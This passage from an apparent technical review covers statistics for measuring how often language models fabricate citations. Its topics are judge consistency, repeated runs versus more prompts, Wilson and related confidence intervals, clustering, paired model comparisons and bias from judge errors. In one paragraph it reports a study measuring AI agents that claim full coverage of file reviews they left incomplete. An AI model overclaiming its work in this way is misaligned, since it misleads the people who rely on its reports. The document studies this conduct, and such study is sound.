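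*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, provides the most direct data on citations. A judge graded citations of laws twice, giving 137 verdicts on whether the report described the law faithfully and 204 on whether the law supported the claim. About 10% of the labels changed on each question, but only 4% of the faithfulness scores and 6% of the support scores changed, because some labels earn the same score. For example, a "minor omission" earns as much as a fully consistent description.

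The judge's labels differed from a legal expert's on 12% of the faithfulness verdicts and 14% of the support verdicts, not much more often than they changed between runs. Some of its apparent errors are therefore probably due to chance. A second expert also disagreed with the first on 20% of the faithfulness verdicts and 12% of the support verdicts.

Newer judges may be steadier. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete file reviews by AI agents eight times each, deciding whether the review admitted the gap, didn't mention it or claimed full coverage. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time, and the main rates changed by less than one percentage point. The task didn't involve sources, so the judge may not be as steady on citations.

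There is even less evidence on how much fabrication rates vary when the tested model answers again. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, references that recurred across runs were much more likely to be real. That result doesn't show how much the rate varies, because a model could invent two different articles in every run and its fabrication rate would stay the same.

### More runs or more prompts

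Suppose that researchers give a model n prompts, K times each, and record whether each answer contains an invented citation. Some prompts nearly always produce one and others almost never do. The variance of these probabilities across prompts is the between-item variance. If a prompt produces an invented citation with probability p, the result of a single run has variance p(1 − p), and the average of this over all prompts is the within-item variance. The measured rate then has

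variance = between-item variance / n + within-item variance / (nK)

More runs reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both.

In a hypothetical test of 200 prompts, the between-item variance is 0.12 and the within-item variance is 0.04. They add up to 0.16, the variance of a single yes-or-no result when the fabrication rate is 20% (0.2 × 0.8). If a prompt produces a fabrication with probability p, two runs of it give different results with probability 2p(1 − p). The within-item variance is the average of p(1 − p) across prompts, so the average flip rate is twice that variance, or 8%.

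With one run per prompt, the standard error is √(0.16 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. Five runs per prompt reduce the within-item part of the variance to 0.008, so the standard error becomes √(0.128 / 200), or 2.5 points. Even with unlimited runs, it can't fall below √(0.12 / 200), or 2.4 points.

| Design | Standard error for prompts of this kind | Standard error for these exact prompts |
|---|---|---|
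| 200 prompts, 1 run | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 200 prompts, 5 runs | 2.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 200 prompts, unlimited runs | 2.4 points | 0 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 run | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |

The last column applies when only these prompts matter, for example when a company wants to know how a model does on a fixed list of questions. The choice of prompts then adds no uncertainty, and more runs reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as one might expect.

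A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 answers from 200 prompts and five runs as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.16 / 1,000), or 1.3 points. The correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75, so the correct variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.75 = 4 times as large, and the correct standard error is twice as large, or 2.5 points. Cluster-robust intervals avoid this mistake by keeping answers to the same prompt together.

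Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found almost the same pattern in real data. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and scored the answers with automated tests instead of a judge. Pooled intervals were typically about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. Unlimited runs would have narrowed a correct interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. These figures come from a low temperature of 0.3. At higher temperatures, answers would probably vary more and repetition would help more.

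If the variances in the example were reversed, with 0.04 between prompts and 0.12 within them, five runs would reduce the standard error from 2.8 to 1.8 points. Researchers can find out which variance is larger by running a sample of prompts two or three times. With a single run, they can't separate the two.

Cost matters as well. If each prompt costs c to write and each answer costs a to generate and check, a fixed budget buys a number of prompts proportional to 1 / (c + Ka). Substituting this into the variance and minimizing over K gives

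best K = √[(within-item variance / between-item variance) × (c / a)]

In the example, where the ratio of the variances is 1/3, two runs per prompt are best if a prompt costs 12 times as much as an answer, but they are only slightly better than one. The budget for 200 prompts with one run each would also cover about 186 prompts with two runs, which lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 2.7 points, or 153 with five runs, which raises it to 2.9. If a person has to check every citation in every answer, answers are expensive too, and one run per prompt is usually best.

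Repeating only the judge's verdicts helps even less. Suppose that 0.03 of the within-item variance comes from the model's answers and 0.01 from the judge. Grading each answer five times then cuts the total variance of 0.16 by only 0.008, and the standard error stays at 2.8 points after rounding. Ayyagari found a similar pattern on the Arena-Hard leaderboard with Gemini as the judge. Uncertainty from the choice of prompts alone made six of nine neighboring pairs too close to separate, and the number was still six after adding the judge's variation. Ayyagari nevertheless recommends running the judge at least five times, which makes more sense for decisions about individual answers than for estimating an overall rate.

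### What a majority vote does to a rate

Averaging the verdicts from several runs leaves the expected rate unchanged. A majority vote usually changes it, because it pushes each item towards the verdict that the judge gives more often. If a judge flags a citation with probability p, a majority of three runs flags it with probability

3p² − 2p³

A citation that the judge flags in 20% of runs ends up flagged 10.4% of the time, and one that it flags in 80% of runs ends up flagged 89.6% of the time.

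Suppose a judge always flags 50 of 1,000 citations, flags each of another 200 in 20% of runs, and never flags the rest. The flagged rate averages 9%, whether a study uses a single run or the mean of many. A majority vote gives 7.1% with three runs and 6.2% with five, and approaches 5% as the number of runs grows. Two studies that use the same judge on the same answers could therefore report different rates because they took majority votes over different numbers of runs.

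Whether the vote improves the estimate depends on how many of the 200 doubtful citations are faulty. If none are, the true rate is 5% and voting removes false alarms. If all are, the true rate is 25% and voting discards some of the few correct flags they received. In *Rating Roulette*, taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy on those summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 points over an average single run. But higher balanced accuracy doesn't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the rate, as Godbole and Jia's comparison of judges illustrates.

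Voting over new answers from the tested model measures the share of prompts for which the model usually invents a citation. But someone who asks a question once faces the average rate, which also counts inventions on prompts where the model invents a citation only occasionally.

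## Confidence intervals for fabrication rates: theory and simulation

Suppose a study checks 50 citations and finds 3 invented, a fabrication rate of 6%. Another 50 from the same model might have included one invented citation or six, so the rate needs an interval. Most benchmark papers don't give one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics. Authors who do give an interval often use the textbook formula, which works worst when samples are small and errors are rare.

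### Two formulas for the same count

Each citation is either invented or not. If the true rate is p, the share of inventions among n independent citations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With a large n, that share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p in 95% of samples. Nobody knows p, so the textbook method, the Wald interval, uses the observed rate p̂ instead:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

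For 3 fabrications in a sample of 50, the standard error is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 50) = 0.034, and the interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%. The true rate cannot be negative, nor can it be zero, because the sample contains three fabrications.

The Wilson interval keeps p in the standard error. It contains every p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from that same p:

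(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² × p(1 − p) / n, where z = 1.96

If the true rate were 16.2%, for example, the standard error would be 5.2 points, and the observed 6% would be just 1.96 standard errors too low. Solving the quadratic equation gives both limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 fabrications in 50, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 2.1% to 16.2%. It extends further above the observed 6% than below it, as it should, because the true rate has more room above 6%. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) uses Wilson intervals for how often a model follows instructions about citations, and Naboulsi uses them in graphs of raw fabrication rates.

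The Wald and Wilson intervals differ most when a study finds no fabricated citations. For 0 in 75, the Wald standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 75 citations can't prove that the model never fabricates one. Wilson's upper limit is z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/78.84, or 4.9%.

Two other methods give similar answers. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For 3 invented citations in 50, its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of three or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the chance of three or more is 2.5%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate is before seeing the data. If every rate is equally plausible under the prior, 3 invented and 47 sound citations lead to a Beta(4,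 48) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

| Method | 3 invented in 50 | 0 invented in 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.6% to 12.6% | 0% to 0% |
| Simple bootstrap | 0% to 14% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 2.1% to 16.2% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.3% to 16.5% | 0% to 4.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 2.2% to 16.2% | 0.03% to 4.7% |
| Wald, after adding 2 invented and 2 sound | 1.5% to 17.0% | −0.9% to 6.0% |

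In *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, Kahouadji (2025) compares methods for every sample size up to 1,000 and prefers the one in the last row, which adds four imaginary observations. This method is easy to calculate by hand, but its lower limit can still be negative when a study finds no fabrications, so the Wilson interval is more convenient when fabrications are rare.

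These formulas are also useful when a model fabricates few or no citations. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 Thai statute sections it cited in *NitiBench+*, which gives an upper limit of 0.06% on its fabrication rate if the citations were independent. Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, for an interval of about 0.004% to 0.11%. A difference of one invented citation is no evidence that Fable 5.2 is worse than Fable 5.1.

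### How often the intervals contain the truth

Researchers can use simulation to test how often an interval contains the true rate, because they choose that rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100% and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each of four sample sizes from 3 to 100. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve behind the Wald interval. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size.

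The Bayesian result is weaker evidence for the method than it appears, because the simulation guaranteed correct average coverage by drawing its rates from the same distribution that the method uses as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test with mismatched priors, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true value at least as often as the Wald intervals did.

The Wald interval performs worse in Arawjo's study, which accompanies the statistics package evalstats, because seven of the study's twelve true rates are extreme (at most 10% or at least 90%).

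| Items | Wald | Bootstrap | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% | 94% |
| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% | 95% |
| 80 | 90% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% | 95% |

Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true value 97.6% of the time and were about 10% wider than Wilson's. When Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap did better than in simulation, with 86% coverage at 15 items and 95% at 100. The simulated coverage rates are probably the better guide for a model that rarely invents citations.

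If a model fabricates 2% of its citations, a sample of 50 contains no fabrications 36% of the time. The Wald interval for each of those samples is 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate, so Wald coverage can't exceed 64%. The Wilson interval misses the true rate only when the sample contains three or more fabrications, which happens 8% of the time. Its 92% coverage is slightly below the nominal 95% because Wilson intervals are accurate on average across rates, but not at every rate.

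Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation with large benchmarks in mind. Bowyer and colleagues also accept it for thousands of items, but object to it below a few hundred. For fabrication rates, though, the number of fabricated citations matters more than the total number of citations. With three fabrications in 5,000 citations, the Wald interval still has a negative lower limit (−0.01% to 0.13%), whereas the Wilson interval is 0.02% to 0.18%.

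A margin of error of two percentage points is excellent for a fabrication rate of 40% but useless for a rate of 1%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) therefore argues for setting the margin relative to the rate. A margin of half the rate requires a sample of about 23 citations when the rate is 40% and about 1,500 when it is 1%.

### The cost of clustering

All of these formulas treat citations as independent, but citations in the same answer tend to be good or bad together. The factor by which this increases the variance, known as the design effect, follows the same formula as for repeated runs of a prompt:

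design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of citations per answer and ρ is the correlation between two citations in the same answer. With 10 citations per answer and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. A study of 1,000 citations therefore has an effective sample size of 1,000/3.7, or about 270. If 200 of the 1,000 citations are fabricated, the Wilson interval is 17.6% to 22.6% with a sample size of 1,000 and 15.7% to 25.2% with a sample size of 270.

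*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that using the smaller number in this way is an approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each prompt has its own fabrication rate and those rates follow a Beta distribution. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered data, such a model was the only method with correct coverage at every sample size, though it again had the advantage of matching the way they generated the data.

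The correlation varies widely between data sets. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people models name in their answers, each of 120 prompts has 20 answers with a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers are as informative as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule and a correlation of about 0.9. Accounting for this correlation widens its margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found practically no increase in the margin for a large collection of human preferences, because users rarely submitted the same prompt twice.

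Miller calculates the clustered standard error directly from the data, without a separate estimate of ρ:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × the sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) over all pairs i ≠ j within the same answer

Here y is 1 for an invented citation and 0 for a sound one, and ȳ is the overall rate. If one answer contains two invented citations, both values of y are above ȳ, so the product of their deviations from ȳ is positive and increases the variance. On three real benchmarks, the clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary ones.

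### Resampling whole prompts

The number of citations varies from answer to answer, so the rate per citation is a ratio of two uncertain totals. The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for this ratio without a special formula. In the first section's example, 100 prompts produced 150 citations, and 15 answers with four citations each contained two inventions apiece. Researchers list each prompt's citation and invention counts, including the 40 prompts that produced no citations. As with kappa, they then draw 100 prompts from this list with replacement, divide total inventions by total citations, and repeat this 10,000 times to obtain the interval.

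Here the interval from resampling prompts runs from about 13% to 27%, much the same as from resampling the 150 citations individually. If all 30 invented citations came from just five answers with six citations each, resampling prompts would give about 5% to 35%. Resampling citations would still give 13% to 27%, which is far too narrow. In *Who Gets Named*, resampling answers instead of whole prompts makes the intervals about a third too narrow.

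Zhao, Tang and Qian resampled their 144 questions 1,000 times. With the plain request, they could confirm 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references, with an interval of 33.5% to 42.6%. Treating the 720 references as independent would give a margin of 3.5 points instead of about 4.6, so the design effect is roughly 1.6 and the correlation between references for the same question is about 0.16. Their intervals for unresolved references must come from a different calculation. With the year window, GPT-4o's margins are about 1.3 points for confirmed references, 4.1 for fabricated ones and 8.4 for unresolved ones. Because the three shares add up to 100%, the margin for unresolved references shouldn't exceed the sum of the other two, about 5.4 points. The reported 8.4 points is close to what 144 yes-or-no observations, one per question, would give.

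The same resampling works for F1 and for differences between models, but it is still unreliable in small samples. Arawjo advises against nearly all bootstrap intervals below 100 items. For F1, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow and recommend a Bayesian alternative. Their method adds one to each of the four counts in the table of verdicts, draws 2,000 plausible tables from the matching Dirichlet distribution (an extension of the Beta to several categories), and calculates F1 for each. The same method works for kappa. For a simple rate with independent items, there is no reason to prefer the bootstrap to the Wilson interval.

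### Too few sources

Resampling clusters works only if there are enough of them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems with many variants of each template. A model's score on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. When the 100 problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. In that second design, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 51% of the time, and intervals from a bootstrap over templates contained it only 85% of the time.

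The result was worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. With 40 tasks from two repositories, a bootstrap over repositories had 53% coverage. With a single repository, coverage was 0% because every resample contains the same repository, so the interval has zero width.

Qiu recommends estimating the correlation from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier models' results, and using it to widen the ordinary interval. On GSM-Symbolic, the pilot correlation was 0.74, so with ten variants per template the interval should be √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8 times as wide. This widening raised coverage to 93%. A correlation that high also makes adding variants nearly pointless, since going from five to ten per template reduces the standard deviation by about 2%.

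The pilot also needs enough sources. Predictions of how much concentration would increase the standard deviation had errors ranging from −38% to +20% with six source questions, and from −11% to +16% with 15. The predictions also had to account for the total number of sources. When 8 of 10 eligible repositories are drawn, the selection can vary little between draws, and ignoring this produced errors of 25% to 35% on SWE-bench.

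Some groupings, however, such as subject or difficulty level, are not sets of sources. When Qiu let the mix of subjects and difficulty levels in a math test vary between draws, ordinary intervals had only 58% coverage. Fixing the mix raised coverage to 99%. Zhao, Tang and Qian divide their questions equally among six fields, so a bootstrap could draw questions within each field instead of drawing the fields.

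A fabrication study that builds 100 legal questions from 10 templates could have the same problem as GSM-Symbolic, although the correlation between questions from the same template might be much lower. On SWE-bench, the correlation between tasks from the same repository was only about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

A study can also have too few models. Naboulsi analyzed answers with a regression that gives each question and each model its own baseline, so repeated answers to a hard question don't count as separate evidence. The original 43,200 answers came from only three model families. The main analysis did not let the effect of further training vary between families, because three are too few to estimate that variation reliably. Adding questions would not make the result generalize better to other families.

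### Comparing two models

Two rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so readers who compare two models by checking for overlap, as many do, can miss a difference. In Zhao, Tang and Qian's results, asking for a survey of the literature raised the confirmed share of Claude Sonnet's references from 38.1% (33.5% to 42.6%) to 47.5% (42.5% to 52.3%). The intervals overlap slightly, yet the interval for the difference, 2.8 to 16.2 points, excludes zero. If two independent rates have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the rates are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 standard errors is enough for a significant difference.

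Answers to the same prompts allow a still more precise comparison, because hard prompts tend to be hard for both models. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. Suppose that models A and B answer the same 400 prompts, with the following numbers of answers that contain an invented citation.

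| | B invents | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A invents | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| A does not | 20 | 300 | 320 |
| Total | 60 | 340 | 400 |

Model A's fabrication rate is 20% and model B's is 15%. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the interval for the five-point difference runs from −0.3 to 10.3 points. The paired interval for the same data runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, which excludes zero and so indicates a difference.

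McNemar's test uses only the 60 prompts on which the models differ. If the models were equally likely to fabricate, each of these prompts would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would have a probability of 1.3%. The exact test is slightly too conservative, so Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 1.0% here. For the interval, Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price method, which adds one to each of the two counts of disagreement and also gives 1.2 to 8.8 points with these data. In simulations, its coverage never fell below about 92%, while the ordinary bootstrap's coverage averaged 63% with 15 pairs and 89% with 100.

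Two models rarely cite the same works, so their citations can't be paired in this way. Their answers can still be paired by prompt, so a bootstrap of the difference in citation-level rates should draw whole prompts and keep both models' answers together. Zhao, Tang and Qian apparently didn't use this pairing. Their interval for the effect of the survey prompt is as wide as it would be for two unrelated sets of questions, although both conditions used the same 144 questions.

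Clustering also affects comparisons between models differently from single rates. *Who Gets Named* notes that when every model answers every prompt, differences between prompts largely cancel out, so the interval should not be widened by the ordinary design effect. In *DiagnosticIQ*, the three leading models all answered the same questions, so a paired comparison could have a much smaller margin than the 7.5 points on each score. Those 7.5-point margins are therefore not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the three models, which scored within a point of each other, can't be separated.

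### Comparing many models

Twelve models make 66 pairs. If all twelve were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about three false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version, which Naboulsi used for groups of five tests, is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

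For intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction. With 66 comparisons, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.92% for all of them to hold together 95% of the time, which makes them about 70% wider. For p-values, Arawjo prefers the Romano-Wolf method when there are at least 30 items. It resamples the items to estimate how large the biggest difference between any two models would be by chance, which accounts for the correlation between models that answer the same prompts. If any model has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome, Arawjo instead recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's. This matters for fabrications because a good model may have only two or three. The choice of method makes little practical difference, though. In the simulations with yes-or-no data, Bonferroni identified the best model 21% of the time and the other two methods 23%.

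Even a large benchmark can be too small to rank models with similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Five or six of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models were too close to separate, and distinguishing third place from fourth would take about 40,000 questions.

### How many prompts a five-point difference takes

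Miller's formula for the number of prompts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the paired difference / difference²

The 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. In the example with 400 prompts, the models differ on 15% of prompts, so the variance is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475. Detecting a five-point difference then takes 7.85 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460 prompts. With separate prompts for each model, the variance would be 0.16 + 0.1275 = 0.2875, and each model would need about 900 prompts.

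Clustering raises the required sample sizes. If the 460 prompts came in groups of ten on the same topic, and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.1, the study would need 1.9 times as many prompts, or about 880. If a study compares separate samples of citations, with ten citations per answer and a correlation of 0.3 within an answer, it needs about 3,300 citations from each model, or 330 answers.

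Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example that requires 969 to detect a three-point difference. That example assumes scores without random variation between answers. With the variance from the 400 prompts above, detecting the same difference would require nearly 1,300 questions.

Setting the temperature to zero does not reduce the number of questions needed. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The variance between questions is 1/12, and random variation between answers to the same question adds 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the random variation disappears but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total for a single run is unchanged, and averaging over repeated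 runs can no longer reduce it.

If a study finds no difference, readers need to know how likely it was to detect one. Naboulsi predicted that further training would increase fabrication most on obscure topics, but found no such pattern. The study had a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect with the original twelve models, and an 83% chance with fifteen. The fifteen-model result is therefore somewhat better evidence against the prediction, but neither result rules out a smaller effect.

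### Errors that no sampling interval covers

All these intervals describe what would happen if researchers drew more prompts of the same kind and graded them in the same way. Fable 5.1's upper limit of 0.06% applies to questions like those in *NitiBench+*, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the model invents medical papers. The intervals also do not account for users who ask about more obscure topics than the benchmark does, or for later versions of the model.

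Errors in the verdicts can make an interval even less accurate. When Claude Sonnet was given the plain request, the interval for its fabrication rate, based on verdicts from Zhao, Tang and Qian's software, was 12.6% to 19.0%. Their hand check implies a rate of about 37%, far above that interval.

More data makes this problem worse. The judge from the 150-citation example flags 26% of citations when 20% are faulty. With 150 independent citations, the interval is about 20% to 34%, which just about reaches the true rate. With 100,000, it is 25.7% to 26.3%, which excludes the true rate. Correcting this means shifting the interval as well as widening it, and the shift requires an estimate of the judge's errors.

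## How judge errors distort an effect, and how to correct for them

A study that uses a single judge can overstate or understate its effects. Which of these happens depends on whether the effect is a rate or a difference between two rates, whether the judge errs equally often on both sides of a comparison, and how the researchers chose the result they reported.

### Rates

Take 1,000 citations of which 20 are faulty, and a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The judge flags 18 of the 20 faulty citations. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 sound ones, which is 49, so it flags 67 in total. A true rate of 2% therefore reads as 6.7%. In general,

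observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

| True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 56% |

At a true rate of one third, this judge's misses and false alarms cancel. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. The crossover is at (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), the same point Lee and colleagues derive for accuracy scores. With faults as the positive class, the judge in their main example has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, so it overstates fault rates below 25% and understates higher ones. Good models mostly have low fabrication rates, so a single judge will usually overstate them.

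### Differences with equal errors

Now suppose the judge grades two models and has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. Subtracting one observed rate from the other removes the constant false alarms and leaves

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound and faulty attributions equally often. Here it is 0.85. If one model fabricates 20% of its citations and another 10%, the measured rates are 22% and 13.5%, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 8.5 points. Ratios shrink more when faults are rare. True rates of 4% and 2% are measured as 8.4% and 6.7%, so a doubling appears as an increase of about 25%.

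Equal errors can't create a difference where none exists, and they can't reverse one as long as J is positive. They do make real differences harder to detect. Separating 20% from 10% with this judge takes about 60% more independent citations than it would with perfect verdicts, because the difference is smaller and the false alarms add variance. (The next section follows a real contrast that measurement error roughly halved.)

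### Differences with unequal errors

A judge may be stricter with one model's citations than with another's. Godbole and Jia's judges, for instance, tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased their sources heavily, which would penalize a model that paraphrases more. Suppose both models have a true rate of 20% and the judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 95% for model A and 85% for model B. The observed rates are

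A: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 22%

B: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 30%

The judge's errors cause the entire eight-point difference. With 1,000 independent citations per model, the difference is about four standard errors from zero, and collecting more citations would only make it look more certain. Errors that differ between models can also reverse their ranking. If A's true rate were 25% and B's 17%, the measured rates would be 26% for A and 28% for B.

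When two models have the same true fabrication rate, the false difference between their measured rates is the gap in the judge's sensitivity times the true rate, plus the gap in its specificity times one minus the true rate. At a true rate of 2%, a ten-point gap in specificity creates a difference of 9.8 points, while a ten-point gap in sensitivity creates a difference of 0.2 points. When fabrications are rare, it is therefore far more important that the judge wrongly flags sound citations at the same rate for both models than that it catches fabricated ones equally often.

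### Selection

If researchers report only significant results, they will exaggerate the effect on average, even when their measurement is unbiased. For example, if the true effect is 5 points and the standard error is 4, an estimate has to exceed 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 points to be significant. About 24% of studies would get an estimate that large, and those estimates would average about 10 points, twice the true effect, although the average over all studies would be 5.

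Published effects can be too large even when judge errors make the measured effect too small on average. With J at 0.85, the expected effect falls to 4.25 points and only about 18% of studies reach significance, but the estimates from those studies still average about 10 points because the significance threshold stays the same.

Choosing among judges is another form of selection. In the dental coaching study, a researcher who picked the judge after seeing the results could have reported either a large difference between the two models or almost none.

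Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science studies with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt, which gave 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant effect in the reference labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. For the hypotheses with a significant effect in the reference labels, at least one combination missed the effect in 98.1% of cases, and at least one produced a significant effect in the opposite direction in 68.3%.

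The first figure is less surprising than it looks. Sixty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 95% of the time, and Baumann and colleagues ran 1.4 million regressions, an average of nearly 600 per hypothesis. Some of the effects they classed as null may also be real, with too few reference labels to detect them. The reversals are stronger evidence of a problem, because unequal errors can easily turn a real effect into a significant one of the opposite sign, which chance seldom does.

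A researcher who picks one reasonable combination without looking at the results faces a smaller risk. Baumann and colleagues put the chance of a wrong conclusion at about 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest, and it approached 70% for results near the significance threshold. Missed effects were more common than false ones, as one would expect if shrinkage is common. The paper also reports a "Type M" risk of 41% to 77% for errors in the size of correctly detected effects. It defines this error as exaggeration in one place and as any distortion of size in another, so the figure doesn't establish that single judges overstate effects. The tasks were all social science labelling, and none involved checking citations. The risk of a wrong conclusion also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humor to more than 65% for classifying ideology.

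Researchers can choose a judge more safely by comparing candidates with human labels before they see any results. The usual criteria, F1 and kappa, are poor guides to how well a judge estimates a rate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) tested ways of deciding whether the products, films and businesses a model recommended exist in a catalog. Against 201 human labels, a popular fuzzy matching rule had an F1 of 0.86, and a judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.90. But the rule understated the share of non-existent items by 14 percentage points, while the judge overstated it by 4. On Amazon toys, the rule was off by 28 points and the judge by about 1.

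Ravikumar chose the judge on this net error, which suits estimating a single rate but is less suitable for comparing models. The judge's 16 false alarms and 8 misses partly cancelled, and the balance would change with the share of non-existent items. A judge whose errors cancel exactly at one rate still shrinks differences by the factor J.

### Why high agreement doesn't help

Many studies report high agreement between a judge and people, then run significance tests on the judge's raw verdicts. Arawjo simulated this practice with judges whose bias differed between the groups they were comparing. On five-point ratings, false positives were most common when agreement measures such as weighted kappa were between about 0.80 and 0.90. The false positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

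This happens because reducing a judge's random noise shrinks the standard error but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a judge rates 200 answers from each of two equally good models, the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.3 to every score of one model. If the judge's random noise has a standard deviation of 2, its scores have a correlation of 0.45 with the human scores within each group. The standard error of the difference is then 0.22, and the difference is significant in about 27% of studies. Reducing the noise to 0.3 without changing the bias raises the correlation to 0.96 and cuts the standard error to 0.10, so the false difference is significant in 82% of studies. When scores are whole numbers, the risk falls again near perfect agreement, probably because rounding removes a small bias when there is little noise.

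A higher kappa leaves less room for bias when verdicts are yes-or-no, because a judge can be biased on them only by getting some of them wrong. In Arawjo's simulations, a higher kappa did reduce false positives, but a kappa of 0.81 still went with a false positive rate of about 37%. Overall kappa can miss a bias between models. For example, the judge that reported 22% and 30% for two equally good models has an average specificity of 90% over the two, which gives it an overall kappa of 0.72. A judge with 90% specificity for both models would have the same kappa but wouldn't produce the false eight-point difference.

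Arawjo also gives a real case, in which six models from six providers rated 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Their average scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters. A test on the models' scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but a test on the raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). The models rated essays on "Being busy" 0.15 points too high and those on "Distance learning" 0.06 points too low. These small biases were enough to produce the difference because there were hundreds of essays.

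### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

If sensitivity and specificity are known, solving the formula for the observed rate gives the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

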